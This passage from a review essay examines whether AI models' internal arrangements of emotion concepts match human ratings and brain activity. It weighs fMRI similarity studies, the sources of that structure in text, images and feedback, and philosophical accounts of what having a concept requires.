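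Du and colleagues centred a sphere with a radius of three voxels on one voxel. A full sphere of that size holds 123 voxels, so each clip produces a pattern of 123 numbers. Comparing the patterns for every pair of clips gives a similarity table for that spot in the brain. They computed the Spearman correlation between this table and the one from a model's map, and assigned the result to the central voxel. They then moved the sphere to the next voxel and repeated the procedure across the whole brain.

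A high score at a location would mean, for example, that the activity patterns there for a slipping climber and a snake are alike but differ from the pattern for a laughing baby, and that the model arranges the three clips the same way. Du and colleagues averaged the scores within 15 cortical and 10 subcortical regions and tested whether the differences between maps were consistent across the five viewers.

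### Where the multimodal map did better

The first three comparisons in the table come from the 2025 version of the study. The last three are controls that Du and colleagues report in the 2026 revision.

| Multimodal map compared with | Where it matched the brain better |
|---|---|
| Language-only map | Emotion-related regions generally |
| Human categories or human scales | Most voxels, even against the better of the two |
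| Both sets of human ratings combined | Substantially better overall |
| Features from an object-recognition network | Higher-order cortical networks |
| 73 concepts that people used to label the clips | Broadly, especially in subcortical regions |
| Motion in the clips | Nearly all voxels |

In the 2025 version, the advantage was clearest in the temporoparietal junction, which is active when people think about other people's thoughts, and in the neighbouring inferior parietal lobule. It also appeared in high-level visual cortex, the medial temporal cortex, the hippocampus, the cerebellum and an area that processes motion. Du and colleagues do not single out the amygdala or the insula, two regions that researchers often associate with emotion.

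The size of the advantage is hard to judge because the 2025 version shows the regional correlations only as bars in a chart. The only figure it gives is that the multimodal map reached up to 160% of the human model's score. The human and multimodal scores could be 0.05 and 0.08, or 0.25 and 0.40. In the first case, both maps would leave nearly all of the brain's geometry unexplained. The 160% is also the maximum, so the typical advantage is smaller.

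Du and colleagues also looked at the encoding weights of single components, such as nostalgia, sexual desire and anger. The weights formed similar patterns across the cortex in all five viewers, so these components are related to something stable in how people process the clips. It is less clear whether that is emotion, since a component that responded to bare skin or crowds would also produce similar patterns across viewers.

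### Emotion or visible content

The brain of someone watching a clip responds to the faces, food, movement and scene layout in it. A map that mixes emotion with visible content could therefore match the brain better than a purer measure of emotion. Qwen2-VL processed the frames of each clip, and some of its components may partly represent content, whereas the raters were asked only about their emotions. The regions where the multimodal map did best include high-level visual cortex and the motion area, where we would expect content to help.

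Visual regions may also represent emotional information. *Occipital-temporal cortical tuning to semantic and affective features of natural images* (Abdel-Ghaffar et al., 2024) describes an earlier study in which visual cortex distinguished clips evoking 11 kinds of emotion better than other regions did. An advantage in visual cortex is therefore ambiguous, because emotion and content overlap both there and in the clips.

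The controls in the 2026 revision help with this problem. If the multimodal map contained only the kind of information an object-recognition network extracts, it should not outperform that network in higher-order regions. But a map with a lot of content and only a little emotion could still outperform object features, concept labels and motion when each is tested separately. The 73 concept labels are also coarse. A labeller can use them to mark that a clip shows a cat or a sport, but not that a player is waiting for a high-five that never comes.

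A stronger test would put all the content features into one encoding model, add the multimodal map, and measure the improvement:

unique contribution = R²(content and map) − R²(content)

Suppose the content features explain 10% of a voxel's variation, the map alone explains 12%, and the two together explain 12.5%. The map explains more than the content features, but adds only 2.5 percentage points to them. Repeating this calculation with the human ratings in place of the map would show which adds more that is specific to emotion.

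Horikawa and colleagues also argue that if emotion ratings predict a region's activity even slightly better than concept labels do, the region should count as encoding either emotional experience or a scene's potential to evoke it. But the labels are so coarse that the ratings could predict better by capturing content the labels miss. For instance, a high rating for craving identifies appetising food more precisely than a label for food does.

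### Noise in the human ratings

Du and colleagues attribute the multimodal map's advantage to the odd-one-out task, which they think captures the brain's geometry more faithfully than rating scales do. But the human maps came from 9 to 17 raters per clip, whereas each clip appeared in about 9,800 of Qwen2-VL's trials. The human ratings are therefore noisier, and would match the brain less well even if they reflected the same geometry as the model's choices.

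If two tables are equally close to the brain's geometry, the less noisy one will score higher by a factor of

√(reliability of model table / reliability of human table)

If the model were perfectly reliable, noise alone could produce the full 160% only if the human table had a reliability of 1/1.6² = 0.39, which seems too low. In the Japanese data that Asanuma and colleagues used, the corrected reliability of the human structure was 0.92, which would give the model an advantage of only 4%. The Cowen and Keltner ratings may be less reliable, and a reliability of 0.83 would be enough for a 10% advantage. Noise could thus explain a small typical advantage but probably not the largest ones. Fitting the multimodal map to far fewer choices, until it was as noisy as the ratings, would show how much of the advantage remains.

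Du and colleagues ruled out one technical explanation, that the method for turning choices into maps had damaged the human data. The resulting human maps matched brain activity about as well as the original ratings did. This check doesn't address noise in the ratings, because the millions of "human" choices were all calculated from those ratings and contain the same errors.

The comparison also mixes the effect of the task with the effect of who did it, because Qwen2-VL made odd-one-out choices while people gave ratings. Researchers could separate these effects by having Qwen2-VL rate every clip on the 34 categories. If its ratings matched brain activity as well as its choices do, the odd-one-out task would not be the source of its advantage. The 30,000 odd-one-out choices that people made for the revision are too few for the reverse test, which would compare people's choices with brain activity.

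### Which clips and how many viewers

For the searchlight analysis, Du and colleagues used only the clips for which an encoding model best predicted the brain's response. They predicted the response to each clip with a model trained on all the others. They describe the selected clips as having the most reliable brain patterns, but reliability normally means that a person's brain responds similarly when they watch the same clip again. A response can be repeatable even if the model fails to predict it.

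This selection could favour one of the maps, depending on which features the encoding model used, and the 2025 version does not specify them. If the model used the multimodal map's 30 numbers, the selection would have kept the clips whose brain responses that map already explained. Using human ratings would have favoured the ratings instead. The 2025 version also gives two sizes for the subset, first 100 clips and then 1,000. A subset of 100 clips would give 4,950 pairs to compare and leave out 95% of the collection, while 1,000 clips would give 499,500 pairs.

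The voxel-wise encoding analysis partly guards against this problem because it did not depend on the selected subset. Du and colleagues report that it showed consistent trends in favour of the multimodal map. But it tests geometry less directly, so it is stronger evidence that the map contains useful information than that its distances are right.

Having only five viewers is a further weakness, although each watched about 2,180 clips and all five showed a similar pattern. If the multimodal map matched brain activity better than ratings do in only half of all people, five randomly chosen people would all show that advantage just 3% of the time. The advantage is therefore probably common, at least for these clips, but its average size is much less certain.

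The significance tests are fragile too. Du and colleagues used t-tests, which assume that differences between people follow a normal distribution, and five values are too few to check that assumption. A test based only on the 32 ways of reversing the signs of the five differences could not give a two-sided p-value below 0.06. And because all five people watched the same clips, their agreement doesn't show that the result would hold for other clips.

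### The revised claim

In the 2025 title and abstract, Du and colleagues claimed that the multimodal map outperformed representations derived from human ratings. In the 2026 preprint, they changed the title and wrote that the map predicts activity in high-level social and emotional regions with accuracy "matching or exceeding" that of self-reports.

The new wording makes a much weaker claim. The argument that rating scales cause the gap between behavioural and neural results requires the model to predict brain activity better than the ratings do. If it only matches them, there is no evidence that millions of similarity choices reveal a geometry that ratings distort. Even the match is uncertain, because with only five people a real difference could easily fail to reach significance.

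The safest reading of the results seems to be that researchers can use a model's choices in place of human ratings to predict brain responses to these clips. That would be interesting even if the choices predicted the responses only as well as the ratings do.

### Maps of emotion in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex

A match between two similarity tables doesn't show how the brain organises emotion concepts or whether it uses anything like a map. Neuroscientists have found map-like codes for physical space, and for some abstract relations, in the hippocampus and connected parts of the frontal lobe. *Structural abstraction of emotion knowledge in hippocampal-prefrontal systems* (Ma and Kragel, 2025) tested whether the same system encodes relations between emotions, using brain scans of 29 people watching short films and emotion ratings from a separate group. A later version appeared in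 *Nature Communications*, and Emory University's *How the Brain Charts Emotion in a Map-like Way* (2026) describes the study for general readers.

The study used the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine, an artificial neural network that models the hippocampal system and is not a language model. It learns by moving through an environment and predicting what it will encounter next. Ma and Kragel made an environment out of emotions by computing a two-dimensional layout from the film ratings and dividing it into an 11-by-11 grid. As the network explored the grid, one group of its units learned to represent particular emotions at particular locations, and another group learned how the locations relate to one another. Both groups had units at five scales, from fine distinctions such as "horrifying" versus "scary" to broad ones such as good versus bad.

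To link the network to the films, the researchers calculated its expected activity at each moment by averaging its activity at the emotions' locations, weighted by the emotion ratings. If a scene's ratings were 70% fear and 30% sadness, the expected activity was 0.7 times the activity at fear's location plus 0.3 times the activity at sadness's location. They then tried to predict these values from the viewers' brain activity, training on all but one of the films and testing on the other.

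Activity in the hippocampus predicted the units for individual emotions, with an average correlation of about 0.054. At fine scales, it predicted these units better than the layout units, by about 0.035. At broad scales, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in weighing goals and outcomes, predicted the layout units better, by about 0.071. The rear of the hippocampus carried slightly more fine-grained information than the front, by about 0.005.

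These effects are statistically clear but very small. A correlation of 0.054 corresponds to about 0.3% of the variation. The study also can't show that the brain's own map has two dimensions, because Ma and Kragel gave the network a two-dimensional grid based on people's ratings. The broad layout units may mostly track whether a scene is pleasant, in which case any region sensitive to pleasantness would predict them. Training the network on a grid with the emotions shuffled would show how much the particular arrangement matters.

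The study adds the possibility that different regions represent emotion at different levels of detail, which would help reconcile it with Horikawa and colleagues' finding that many categories predict brain activity better than a few scales. *Cerebral topographies of perceived and felt emotions* also found variation across the brain, after reducing 46 reported emotions to eight main dimensions based on brain activity. Some regions responded during most emotions, while others, mainly subcortical ones, were more selective.

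The brain may therefore have no single emotion geometry for a model to match. People also differ in how finely they distinguish between emotions. Philip Kragel, the Emory study's senior author, points to research in which people with depression and anxiety made less fine distinctions. A model that represented little besides valence might match the broad structure in prefrontal cortex fairly well but the finer structure in the hippocampus badly. A score averaged over regions and people would hide that difference.

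## Where the structure comes from: text, images and human labels

A language model has no body or nervous system to shape how it arranges emotions, so a human-like arrangement has to come from its training. Researchers have proposed several sources. More than one may contribute, but each leads us to expect something different:

| Source of the resemblance | What we would expect to find |
|---|---|
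| The way people use words | Models that learn only from text have it, it varies with the language of the text, and it is weak for reactions people seldom write about |
| Images of emotional scenes | Networks that learn only from images have it, and adding images to a language model's training improves it |
| Human preferences and published ratings | It is weak before developers train a model on people's judgments of its answers, and agreement is higher on published ratings than on new ones |
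| A world that all systems model | Capable systems have it whatever they learn from, and more capable systems have more of it |

### How word counts can produce a map of emotions

Word counts can contain valence and arousal even if no sentence mentions either. Suppose we collect 100 sentences for each of four emotion words, and each sentence also contains one of four other words. The counts here are invented:

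| | lovely | terrible | shouted | quietly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | 40 | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Calm | 40 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Anger | 10 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Sadness | 10 | 40 | 20 | 30 |

Two differences describe the whole table. "Lovely" minus "terrible" gives a valence axis, with joy and calm at 30 and anger and sadness at −30. "Shouted" minus "quietly" gives an arousal axis, with joy and anger at 10 and calm and sadness at −10. A standard method for finding the directions in which rows vary most would recover both axes, with valence accounting for 90% of the variation and arousal for 10%. The distances between the rows correlate at 0.99 with those in the human rectangle used earlier to explain RSA, even though no two emotion words appear in the same sentence.

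The result depends on which contexts differ most. If the emotion words differed by 30 on "shouted" and "quietly" and by only 10 on "lovely" and "terrible", joy would be closest to anger, and older word embeddings do group the two together. Language models take in much more than neighbouring words, including word order and negation, which may be how they avoid this mistake.

For some other concepts, researchers have derived the geometry mathematically. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from the fact that language models arrange the months in a circle. In ordinary text, how often two months occur together depends only on the interval between them, so January and March co-occur about as often as June and August. In a table of such counts, each row is the row above it shifted by one place. The main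 patterns in any table like this are waves, and if the counts fall off smoothly with the interval, the largest are

cos(2πk/12) and sin(2πk/12)

for month k. Using these two values as coordinates places each month 30° from the last, which makes a circle. Karkada and colleagues prove that this kind of symmetry governs the geometry of word embeddings, and their predictions also match large language models. They explain in a similar way why historical years form a smooth line and why a simple formula can recover a city's latitude and longitude.

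The circle of months can survive even after researchers delete every sentence that names two different months. Karkada and colleagues show that it survives when a hidden variable controls how often words occur together. For months, this variable is presumably the time of year, since January and February both occur with snow and heating bills. Emotion words could work the same way, with the hidden variable being how good or bad an event is. "Joy" and "amusement" would then stay close without ever appearing together, because both occur in sentences about parties and jokes.

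Karkada and colleagues studied months, years and cities, so extending their result to emotion is still a conjecture. If how often emotion words co-occurred depended on how far apart they are on Russell's circle, the same mathematics would produce that circle. Researchers could check this with a large collection of text and a list of emotion words, without training a model. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) makes a related claim about concepts that belong to broader ones. If that claim holds for emotion, co-occurrence could also explain why Llama's emotion words form trees.

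As described earlier, GPT-4o and Claude matched English speakers' emotion concepts better than Korean speakers', even when answering in Korean. We would expect this if English text had supplied most of the structure. Text can also carry structure that seems to belong to the senses. Singh and Chopra found colours arranged in a ring inside models that had learned only from text.

### Valence and arousal compared with smell and movement

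If the structure comes mainly from text, models should agree with people most on features that people express in words and least on features they learn through their senses and movement. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested this on thousands of ordinary words, such as "flower" and "justice".

The human ratings came from two published collections, which psychologists call norms. For the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated 5,553 English words on valence, arousal, dominance and other features, such as size and how easy the word is to imagine. For the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how much they experience words through six senses and through actions of five parts of the body. The two collections share 4,442 words.

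Xu and colleagues gave nearly the same instructions to GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which were trained only on text, and to GPT-4 and Gemini, which were also trained on images. All four received the words as text. The researchers asked the model how much it experienced a word through smell or movement, but it kept replying that it had no biological body, so they asked instead how much "human beings" experience it.

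For each feature, they then checked whether a model agreed with individual people at least as well as people agreed with one another. They found no evidence that the model fell short in 16 of 28 comparisons for non-sensorimotor features, 4 of 24 for sensory features and 2 of 20 for motor features. All six of the sensory and motor cases came from GPT-4.

RSA gave a similar but less regular result. In the two OpenAI models, agreement was about 0.02 lower on sensory features than on non-sensorimotor ones, with a much larger drop of about 0.21 on motor features. In the two Google models, agreement was about 0.23 lower on sensory features and 0.22 lower on motor features. The steady decline from non-sensorimotor to sensory to motor features therefore describes the study as a whole better than either company's models.

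Valence is among the features on which models and people agree most. The correlation with average human ratings was 0.90 for GPT-3.5 and 0.93 for GPT-4. The correlations were much lower for arousal (0.64 for both models) and dominance (0.62 and 0.63). GPT-4 did better on touch (0.76) than on arousal or dominance. But the human arousal ratings in the Glasgow Norms correlate at only 0.62 with those in another published collection, so the models predicted arousal about as well as a different group of people would.

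GPT-3.5's result is the most useful here because it shows that a model can learn which words are pleasant without images. It is weaker evidence about the geometry of emotion concepts, since a model can rate "funeral" as unpleasant without placing grief closer to loneliness than to anger. The RSA scores do not isolate that geometry either, because they combine valence, arousal and dominance with size, gender, concreteness and imageability.

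The label "non-sensorimotor" also leaves out part of what people know about emotion. The Lancaster Norms include interoception, the sense of what is happening inside the body, such as a racing heart. Xu and colleagues class interoception as sensory, but note that it is closely related to emotion and that their labels do not imply otherwise. GPT-3.5's agreement with people on this feature was 1.84 standard deviations below people's agreement with one another, and PaLM and Gemini did worse. GPT-4 agreed with people almost as much as people agreed with one another. Models therefore seem to learn from text how pleasant an emotion is more easily than how it feels in the body, which would fit Gemini's difficulty with clips that viewers called "heart-pounding".

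### What networks learn from images alone

Images also contain a lot of information about how people will feel. In *The perceptual primacy of feeling*, Conwell, Graham and colleagues (2025) studied 180 vision networks, none of which had learned to predict emotion. Most had learned tasks such as recognising objects. The main test used 900 photographs that people had rated for valence, arousal and beauty.

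For each layer of a network, the researchers fitted a formula that predicts a photograph's average rating from the layer's activations. They fitted it to all the photographs but one, predicted the one left out, and repeated this for every photograph. The score is the share of explainable variance:

r(predicted, actual)² / (reliability of the human ratings)²

For valence, the average object-recognition network reached a correlation of 0.663 and the human ratings had a reliability of 0.992, which gives a score of 0.663²/0.992², or about 0.45. The score was 0.51 for arousal and 0.57 for beauty. The best purely visual network reached 0.73, averaged over these three ratings and the beauty ratings of a second set of images.

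The information comes from what the networks learned, not only from their design. Conwell and colleagues compared 72 trained networks with copies that had random weights, and the trained version predicted the ratings better every time. Deeper layers, which tend to represent objects and scenes rather than edges and textures, predicted the ratings best. Networks trained without category labels did as well as those trained on labels assigned by people, so human labels are not necessary for this result.

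But the prediction formula does use human labels, because the researchers fitted it to people's emotion ratings. Suppose one feature of a network responds to snakes and another to puppies. The formula can learn from the ratings that snakes lower valence and puppies raise it, even if the network represents snakes as similar to garden hoses and puppies as similar to cushions. The study therefore shows that visual features contain enough information to predict valence once human ratings connect them to feelings. Whether learning from images arranges scenes by emotion remains untested, and RSA on the unweighted activations would test it directly.

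Prediction accuracy also seems to depend on the type of image. In *Affectless Visual Machines Explain a Majority of Variance in Human Visual Affect* (Graham, Conwell and colleagues, 2024), which included a set of images rated for beauty, landscapes were among the easiest to predict and people and art among the hardest. One reason could be that our reaction to a photograph of a person depends more on what we think is happening.

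Multimodal language models can rate images without a fitted formula. In *Artificial intelligence can emulate human normative judgments on emotional visual scenes*, Romeo and Testolin (2025) found that these models' ratings of emotional images correlated well with people's, although nobody had trained them specifically for this. They conclude that language can support rich emotion concepts. This seems plausible because text could supply the link from snakes to fear that a purely visual network lacks. But the models learned from both text and images, so we can't tell from their ratings alone how much each contributed.

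Vision networks predicted arousal slightly better than valence, relative to what the human ratings allowed, whereas researchers have usually found valence much more easily than arousal inside language models. If images had supplied most of the structure in multimodal models, we might expect arousal to be at least as prominent as valence in those models. This is only a hint in favour of text, because the materials and methods differ so much between studies.

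### Does learning from images improve a language model's emotion concepts?

In the 2025 version of their study, Du and colleagues accepted that language may be enough to produce a coherent arrangement of emotions, but claimed that sensory grounding is critical for one that matches the brain's. Their main evidence was that the multimodal model's map had higher fMRI scores than the language-only model's.

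Du and colleagues supported the claim with studies of blind people. One study found two forms of colour knowledge in the brain: one from the senses, which only sighted people had, and one from language, which both groups had. In another, blind people were less consistent than sighted people about arbitrary facts, such as bananas being yellow, but shared their intuitive theory of how colour works. Du and colleagues suggest that Llama acquired only the language-derived form, while Qwen2-VL acquired an equivalent of both.

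The analogy is less convincing for emotion than for colour. Blind people cannot see yellow, but they feel fear and can hear it in other people's voices. They lack only visual evidence about emotion, whereas a language-only model lacks all bodily and sensory evidence. Adding images gives the model something like sight, but not bodily sensations such as a racing heart.

The comparison between the models is also badly confounded. Qwen2-VL and Llama differ in size and, because they come from different developers, in training text. Qwen2-VL also received the same clips as the people whose brains were scanned, while Llama received captions that leave out much of what was visible. Qwen2-VL might therefore match the brain better because it received more of the same information, regardless of how training on images affected its concepts.

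To isolate vision, a researcher could start from one language model and make two copies. One copy would continue training on images with text, and the other on text alone, including written descriptions of the same images so that both encountered similar facts. Both copies would then judge the clips from captions, and the visual copy would also judge them from video. This separates two effects:

effect of visual training = visual copy on captions − text copy on captions

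effect of visual input = visual copy on video − visual copy on captions

Suppose the correlations with brain activity were 0.20 for the text copy on captions, 0.21 for the visual copy on captions and 0.27 for the visual copy on video. A comparison like Du and colleagues' would show the multimodal model ahead by 0.07, but only 0.01 of that would come from having learned from images. The claim about sensory grounding requires the effect of learning from images to be substantial. The researcher should also repeat the training several times, because two copies can differ by chance.

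Du and colleagues could run part of this experiment without new training by giving Qwen2-VL, which can read text, the captions that Llama received. If Qwen2-VL's map still matched the brain better than Llama's, the difference in input would not explain the result, though differences in model size and developer still could. For tests with both images and text, *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* provides CMES, a collection in which the images and text cover the same emotion categories.

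Du and colleagues' smaller comparison of 22 models already includes some more closely matched pairs. It has two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, one for text and one for video, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B alongside Llama 3.2 Vision 11B. These pairs remove much of the difference in maker and size. But the text models again received captions while the visual models received video, and all 22 were compared with choices calculated from human ratings.

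Xu and colleagues avoided the difference in input by having every model rate written words. They predicted that visual training would help most with the more visual features. To identify these, they measured how strongly people's ratings of each of the 18 features correlate with ratings of visual experience. This correlation is 0.69 for imageability and 0.02 for actions of the torso. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most for the features with stronger correlations, and the strength of the correlation accounted for about 70% of the differences in improvement. For Gemini and PaLM, the figure was 26%.

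This pattern is better evidence than a higher overall score, because a model that was better at everything would not necessarily improve most on visual features. But GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, and Xu and colleagues describe the analysis as a pilot. They also report that a more recent model, DeepSeek-V3, performed comparably to GPT-4. DeepSeek-V3 takes only text, so at least some of GPT-4's improvement may be achievable without images.

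Valence, arousal and dominance are among the seven features least related to vision, so on this account visual training should hardly affect them. GPT-4 scored 0.03 higher than GPT-3.5 on valence, 0.01 higher on dominance and the same on arousal. The valence score had little room to rise, and Gemini scored 0.09 higher than PaLM on valence, but there is no sign here that a model needs images to learn the broad emotional meaning of words.

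In 2026, Du and colleagues removed the mention of sensory grounding from their abstract. They now write that the multimodal model's map differs from models of pure visual perception. Images might still matter for finer distinctions or for matching the brain, but testing this requires comparing models that differ only in visual training.

### Human feedback and published ratings

After learning to predict text, most language models are trained more directly by people, who write example answers or choose the better of two. Someone who prefers a sympathetic reply to a callous one may be drawing on feelings that no text describes, so this training could add emotional knowledge from outside language.

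Xu and colleagues doubt that the later stage of training explains their results. They expect most of a model's knowledge to come from the earlier stage, because developers usually penalise the model for moving too far from what it learned from text. But the penalty limits how much the answers change overall, so a model could change its emotion ratings a good deal while changing little else. They also acknowledge that they could not separate the effects of the two stages, because OpenAI and Google do not release the intermediate versions of their models.

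Open models allow a more direct test. Berg and Kaiser found that the valence direction in OLMo-2-32B was nearly the same before and after preference training, although the model's hidden use of this direction in choices appeared mainly during that training. So, at least in this model, the direction came from text, and preference training changed how the model used it. Running the same test on the distances among many emotions would show whether the rest of the geometry also exists before preference training.

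Models may also have read the ratings on which researchers test them. The Glasgow Norms list each word with its average scores, and researchers had published them before developers trained the models in Xu and colleagues' study. If a model has memorised a share p of the list and correlates at r₀ with people on the rest, its overall correlation is roughly

r = p + (1 − p) · r₀

as long as its ratings are about equally spread in both parts. A model with a true correlation of 0.47 that had memorised 32% of the list would therefore score 0.64.

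Xu and colleagues repeated some of the ratings with other published norms, mainly to check that the results did not depend on the prompt. The comparison also helps with the question of memorisation:

| Correlation with people | GPT-3.5, Glasgow | GPT-3.5, other norms | GPT-4, Glasgow | GPT-4, other norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Arousal | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
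| Dominance | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Concreteness | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

The drops for arousal and valence are about what we would expect if the models had memorised a third or more of the Glasgow list. But the same list includes dominance ratings, and both models did slightly worse on those than on the dominance ratings in the other norms. The wording of the question probably matters too, since each model's arousal ratings under the two sets of instructions correlated at only about 0.55. The other norms are also public, so high agreement with both sets of norms would not rule out memorisation.

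Human similarity ratings published by Kwon and colleagues in 2025 provide a better check for memorisation. They appeared after the release of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, so they were probably not in the models' training data. Both models still correlated with English speakers' ratings at about 0.9, which memorisation cannot easily explain.

Memorisation is also less of a risk with videos. A model can recall the entry for "funeral" from a list in its training data, but a published table usually identifies a clip by a file name, which does not appear in the frames. Cowen and Keltner took clips from sites such as Reddit, where people may have described their reactions beside the same video. A multimodal model trained on such pages could have learned what viewers felt about a particular clip. This is the more likely problem, and newly filmed clips would avoid it.

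Models' training text almost certainly also includes psychology. Many textbooks describe anger as unpleasant and high in arousal, and a model could use that description when asked to rate anger's arousal. This is less of a problem for tests that never mention valence, arousal or the emotion's name, such as recording a model's activations while it processes a story.

### Do capable systems converge on one structure?

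The remaining explanation is that text, images and human judgments all reflect the same world, so any system that models the world well will develop a similar structure. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a general version, the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, their representations approach a shared statistical model of reality, whatever kind of data they learn from.

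Ramidi and Scharp defend a more cautious claim, which they call the Representational Alignment Hypothesis. They argue that representations learned separately from text, images, sound and brain recordings share an underlying geometry, but they do not claim that this geometry reveals a fundamental level of reality.

One study they review shows how such a shared geometry can help match new words to pictures. A simulated learner started with the matching pictures for a few familiar words, then had to match two new words to two new pictures. If one new word was close to "dog" and "horse", it chose the picture that was close to the pictures of a dog and a horse. It was right about 80% of the time with 21 familiar words and about 90% with 83. It did better when it had learned the familiar words in roughly the order children do.

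Other evidence in the review is much weaker. In a study of people listening to stories, the similarity structure of their brain responses correlated with that of two language systems at only about 0.06 and 0.09. Correlations this small can be statistically reliable, but they are far too weak to show a common geometry. Gröger and colleagues' corrections, described earlier, also removed most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry between large networks, leaving mainly agreement about nearest neighbours.

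Evidence is mixed for the prediction that more capable models are more human-like. In Du and colleagues' comparison of 22 models, larger models agreed better with the human benchmark, and larger Llama models had more human-like trees of emotion words. But in Bollepally and colleagues' study, larger Gemma models agreed less with people on emotional sentences. The larger Gemma models might be converging on something other than the human structure, in which case convergence would not explain why models resemble people.

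Ramidi and Scharp also suggest that a shared structure may come from the methods that produce the representations, from the way human brains process information, or from the human environments where we collect all our data. The last two are especially relevant to emotion, because whether a masked stranger is frightening depends on who is looking, while months follow one another whether or not anyone writes about them. Photographs are not an independent check either, because people choose what to photograph and share, and they may photograph weddings more often than arguments.

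This makes the shared-world explanation hard to separate from the one based on word use. Text about emotion reflects real regularities, such as people crying at funerals, and a model could learn them from word counts alone. But the two explanations make different predictions when groups of people arrange emotions differently. English and Korean speakers do this for some emotions, so there may be no single human structure for models to converge on. If researchers trained one model mainly on Korean text and another mainly on English, the word-use explanation would predict two different arrangements, each closer to that of its own speakers. The shared-world explanation would predict that the arrangements become more alike as the models become more capable.

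## What a shared structure shows about having a concept

Suppose a model's arrangement of emotions closely matches the human one, whatever part of its training produced the match. It is tempting to conclude that the model has the concepts people have. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. The model arranges emotions much as people do, both in its answers and in its activations.
2. The model relies on this arrangement when it answers questions about emotion.
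3. What makes a concept the concept of fear is mainly its place among other concepts.
4. So the model has, in large part, the human concept of fear.

Researchers can test the first two premises, but the third is a philosophical claim about what concepts are. The conclusion includes the qualifier "in large part" because people have concepts to different degrees. A four-year-old who is scared of monsters and a psychiatrist who treats phobias both have the concept of fear, but the psychiatrist knows far more about it.

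### What makes a concept the one it is

The third premise is more plausible on some accounts of concepts than on others. On the oldest account, a concept is a rule that determines what it applies to. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of this account, with the haiku as an example. The account suits haiku better than emotions, since nobody has produced a rule that separates every case of fear from every case of anxiety.

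Eleanor Rosch proposed in the 1970s that people categorize things by comparing them with a typical member of the category. A robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, and terror at a charging bear is a more typical case of fear than unease before a dental appointment. In exemplar theories, people compare things with remembered instances instead. Both theories depend on similarity, so a human-like map of similarities would provide much of what they require for having a concept.

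According to conceptual-role accounts, what makes something a particular concept is its connections with other concepts and with what the thinker does. In the same way, a chess bishop is a bishop because of how it moves, whatever its shape. Someone who believed that good news causes fear and that frightened people relax would not have the concept of fear, even if they used the word. On these accounts, the third premise is close to true by definition.

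Words for things that don't exist give this view some support. Ramidi and Scharp point out that "dragon" and its Portuguese equivalent have nearly the same place in maps of their languages' words, close to the words for serpent and monster. They use the example to argue that a shared structure need not reflect anything fundamental in reality. But it also suggests that people can share a concept without ever having met an instance of it, in which case having the concept must depend largely on its relations to other concepts.

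A human-like structure would also help a model deal with new cases. If people learn that a drug reduces fear, they will more readily expect it to reduce anxiety than pride. A model with the same distances between emotions would make the same guesses if it generalised to near neighbours. This seems to be the best reason to care about geometry, because much of a concept's value lies in applying it to new cases.

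But a distance contains much less information than a conceptual role, because it reduces the relation between two emotions to one number. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) lists pairs of similar emotions that differ in a specific way. Guilt concerns something one did, while shame concerns oneself. Fear responds to a present, identified threat, while anxiety responds to a vague future one. Anger responds to a slight against oneself, while indignation responds to the violation of a norm. A model could place guilt and shame as far apart as humans do without representing which of them concerns the act. So even if a concept is nothing more than its role, matching distances are only partial evidence that the model has the right concept.

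### Newman's objection and the mirror case

Bertrand Russell (the philosopher, not the psychologist who drew the circle of emotions) argued that science tells us only about the structure of the physical world, meaning how its parts are related, and not what the parts are like in themselves. In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman objected that we would then know almost nothing about the world, because if there are enough objects, some relation among them will always have whatever structure we choose.

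For example, we could name four coins joy, calm, anger and sadness, then define the "distance" between each pair by copying the human table, with joy and calm 2 apart, joy and anger 4 apart, and so on. The coins would then have the human geometry of emotion, but under a relation we invented for the purpose, so the match would show only how many coins there are.

The obvious reply is that researchers choose the relation before they compare the model with people. They might choose the cosine distance between activations, for example, and the result may or may not match human judgments. Older word embeddings failed such a test when they grouped joy with anger. Because the test can fail, a match is a real finding.

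Part of the objection survives, though, because researchers do make some choices after seeing the data. Suppose they look for a valence axis in a layer with 4,096 activations, using 27 emotions. They need weights w for which

w · hᵢ = rᵢ

for every emotion i, where hᵢ is its list of activations and rᵢ its human rating. This gives 27 equations with 4,096 unknowns. They have an exact solution whenever none of the 27 lists is a weighted sum of the others, and the same would be true if the ratings were lottery numbers. An axis counts as evidence only if it predicts ratings for emotions or words that played no part in fitting it. Sun and colleagues' arousal axis for Llama did badly on such a test.

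A structure can also fit in more than one way, even under a natural relation. In the four-emotion rectangle, for example, reversing valence leaves every distance the same. A mirror system in which the state in joy's position responds to insults and the state in anger's position responds to gifts would therefore still have a perfect similarity table.

One reply is that real emotions are not so symmetrical. Ekman's six basic emotions include four clearly unpleasant ones and only one clearly pleasant one, so no swap of pleasant with unpleasant could preserve all the distances. But this asymmetry only partly solves the problem. Asanuma and colleagues' blind matching, which used structure alone, often got the general kind of emotion right but seldom the exact clip, although noise in the ratings probably caused some of the misses.

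A better reply is that concepts also have links to things outside the map. Suppose a state becomes active when a text describes a snake in a kitchen drawer, makes the word "scared" more likely, and leads the model to advise closing the drawer. This state represents fear, wherever it lies relative to the others. In the mirror system, the state in joy's position responds to insults. If it also leads to angry words and hostile replies, then we were wrong to call it joy. If every link to situations, words and actions were normal, only how the states feel could still be reversed, and that is a separate question from which concepts the system has.

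This reply works, but it changes the third premise, which must now be that a concept depends on both its place among other concepts and its links to situations, words and actions. Similarity tables do not include those links, so a match between tables no longer supports the conclusion without further evidence.

### Whether text can supply the links

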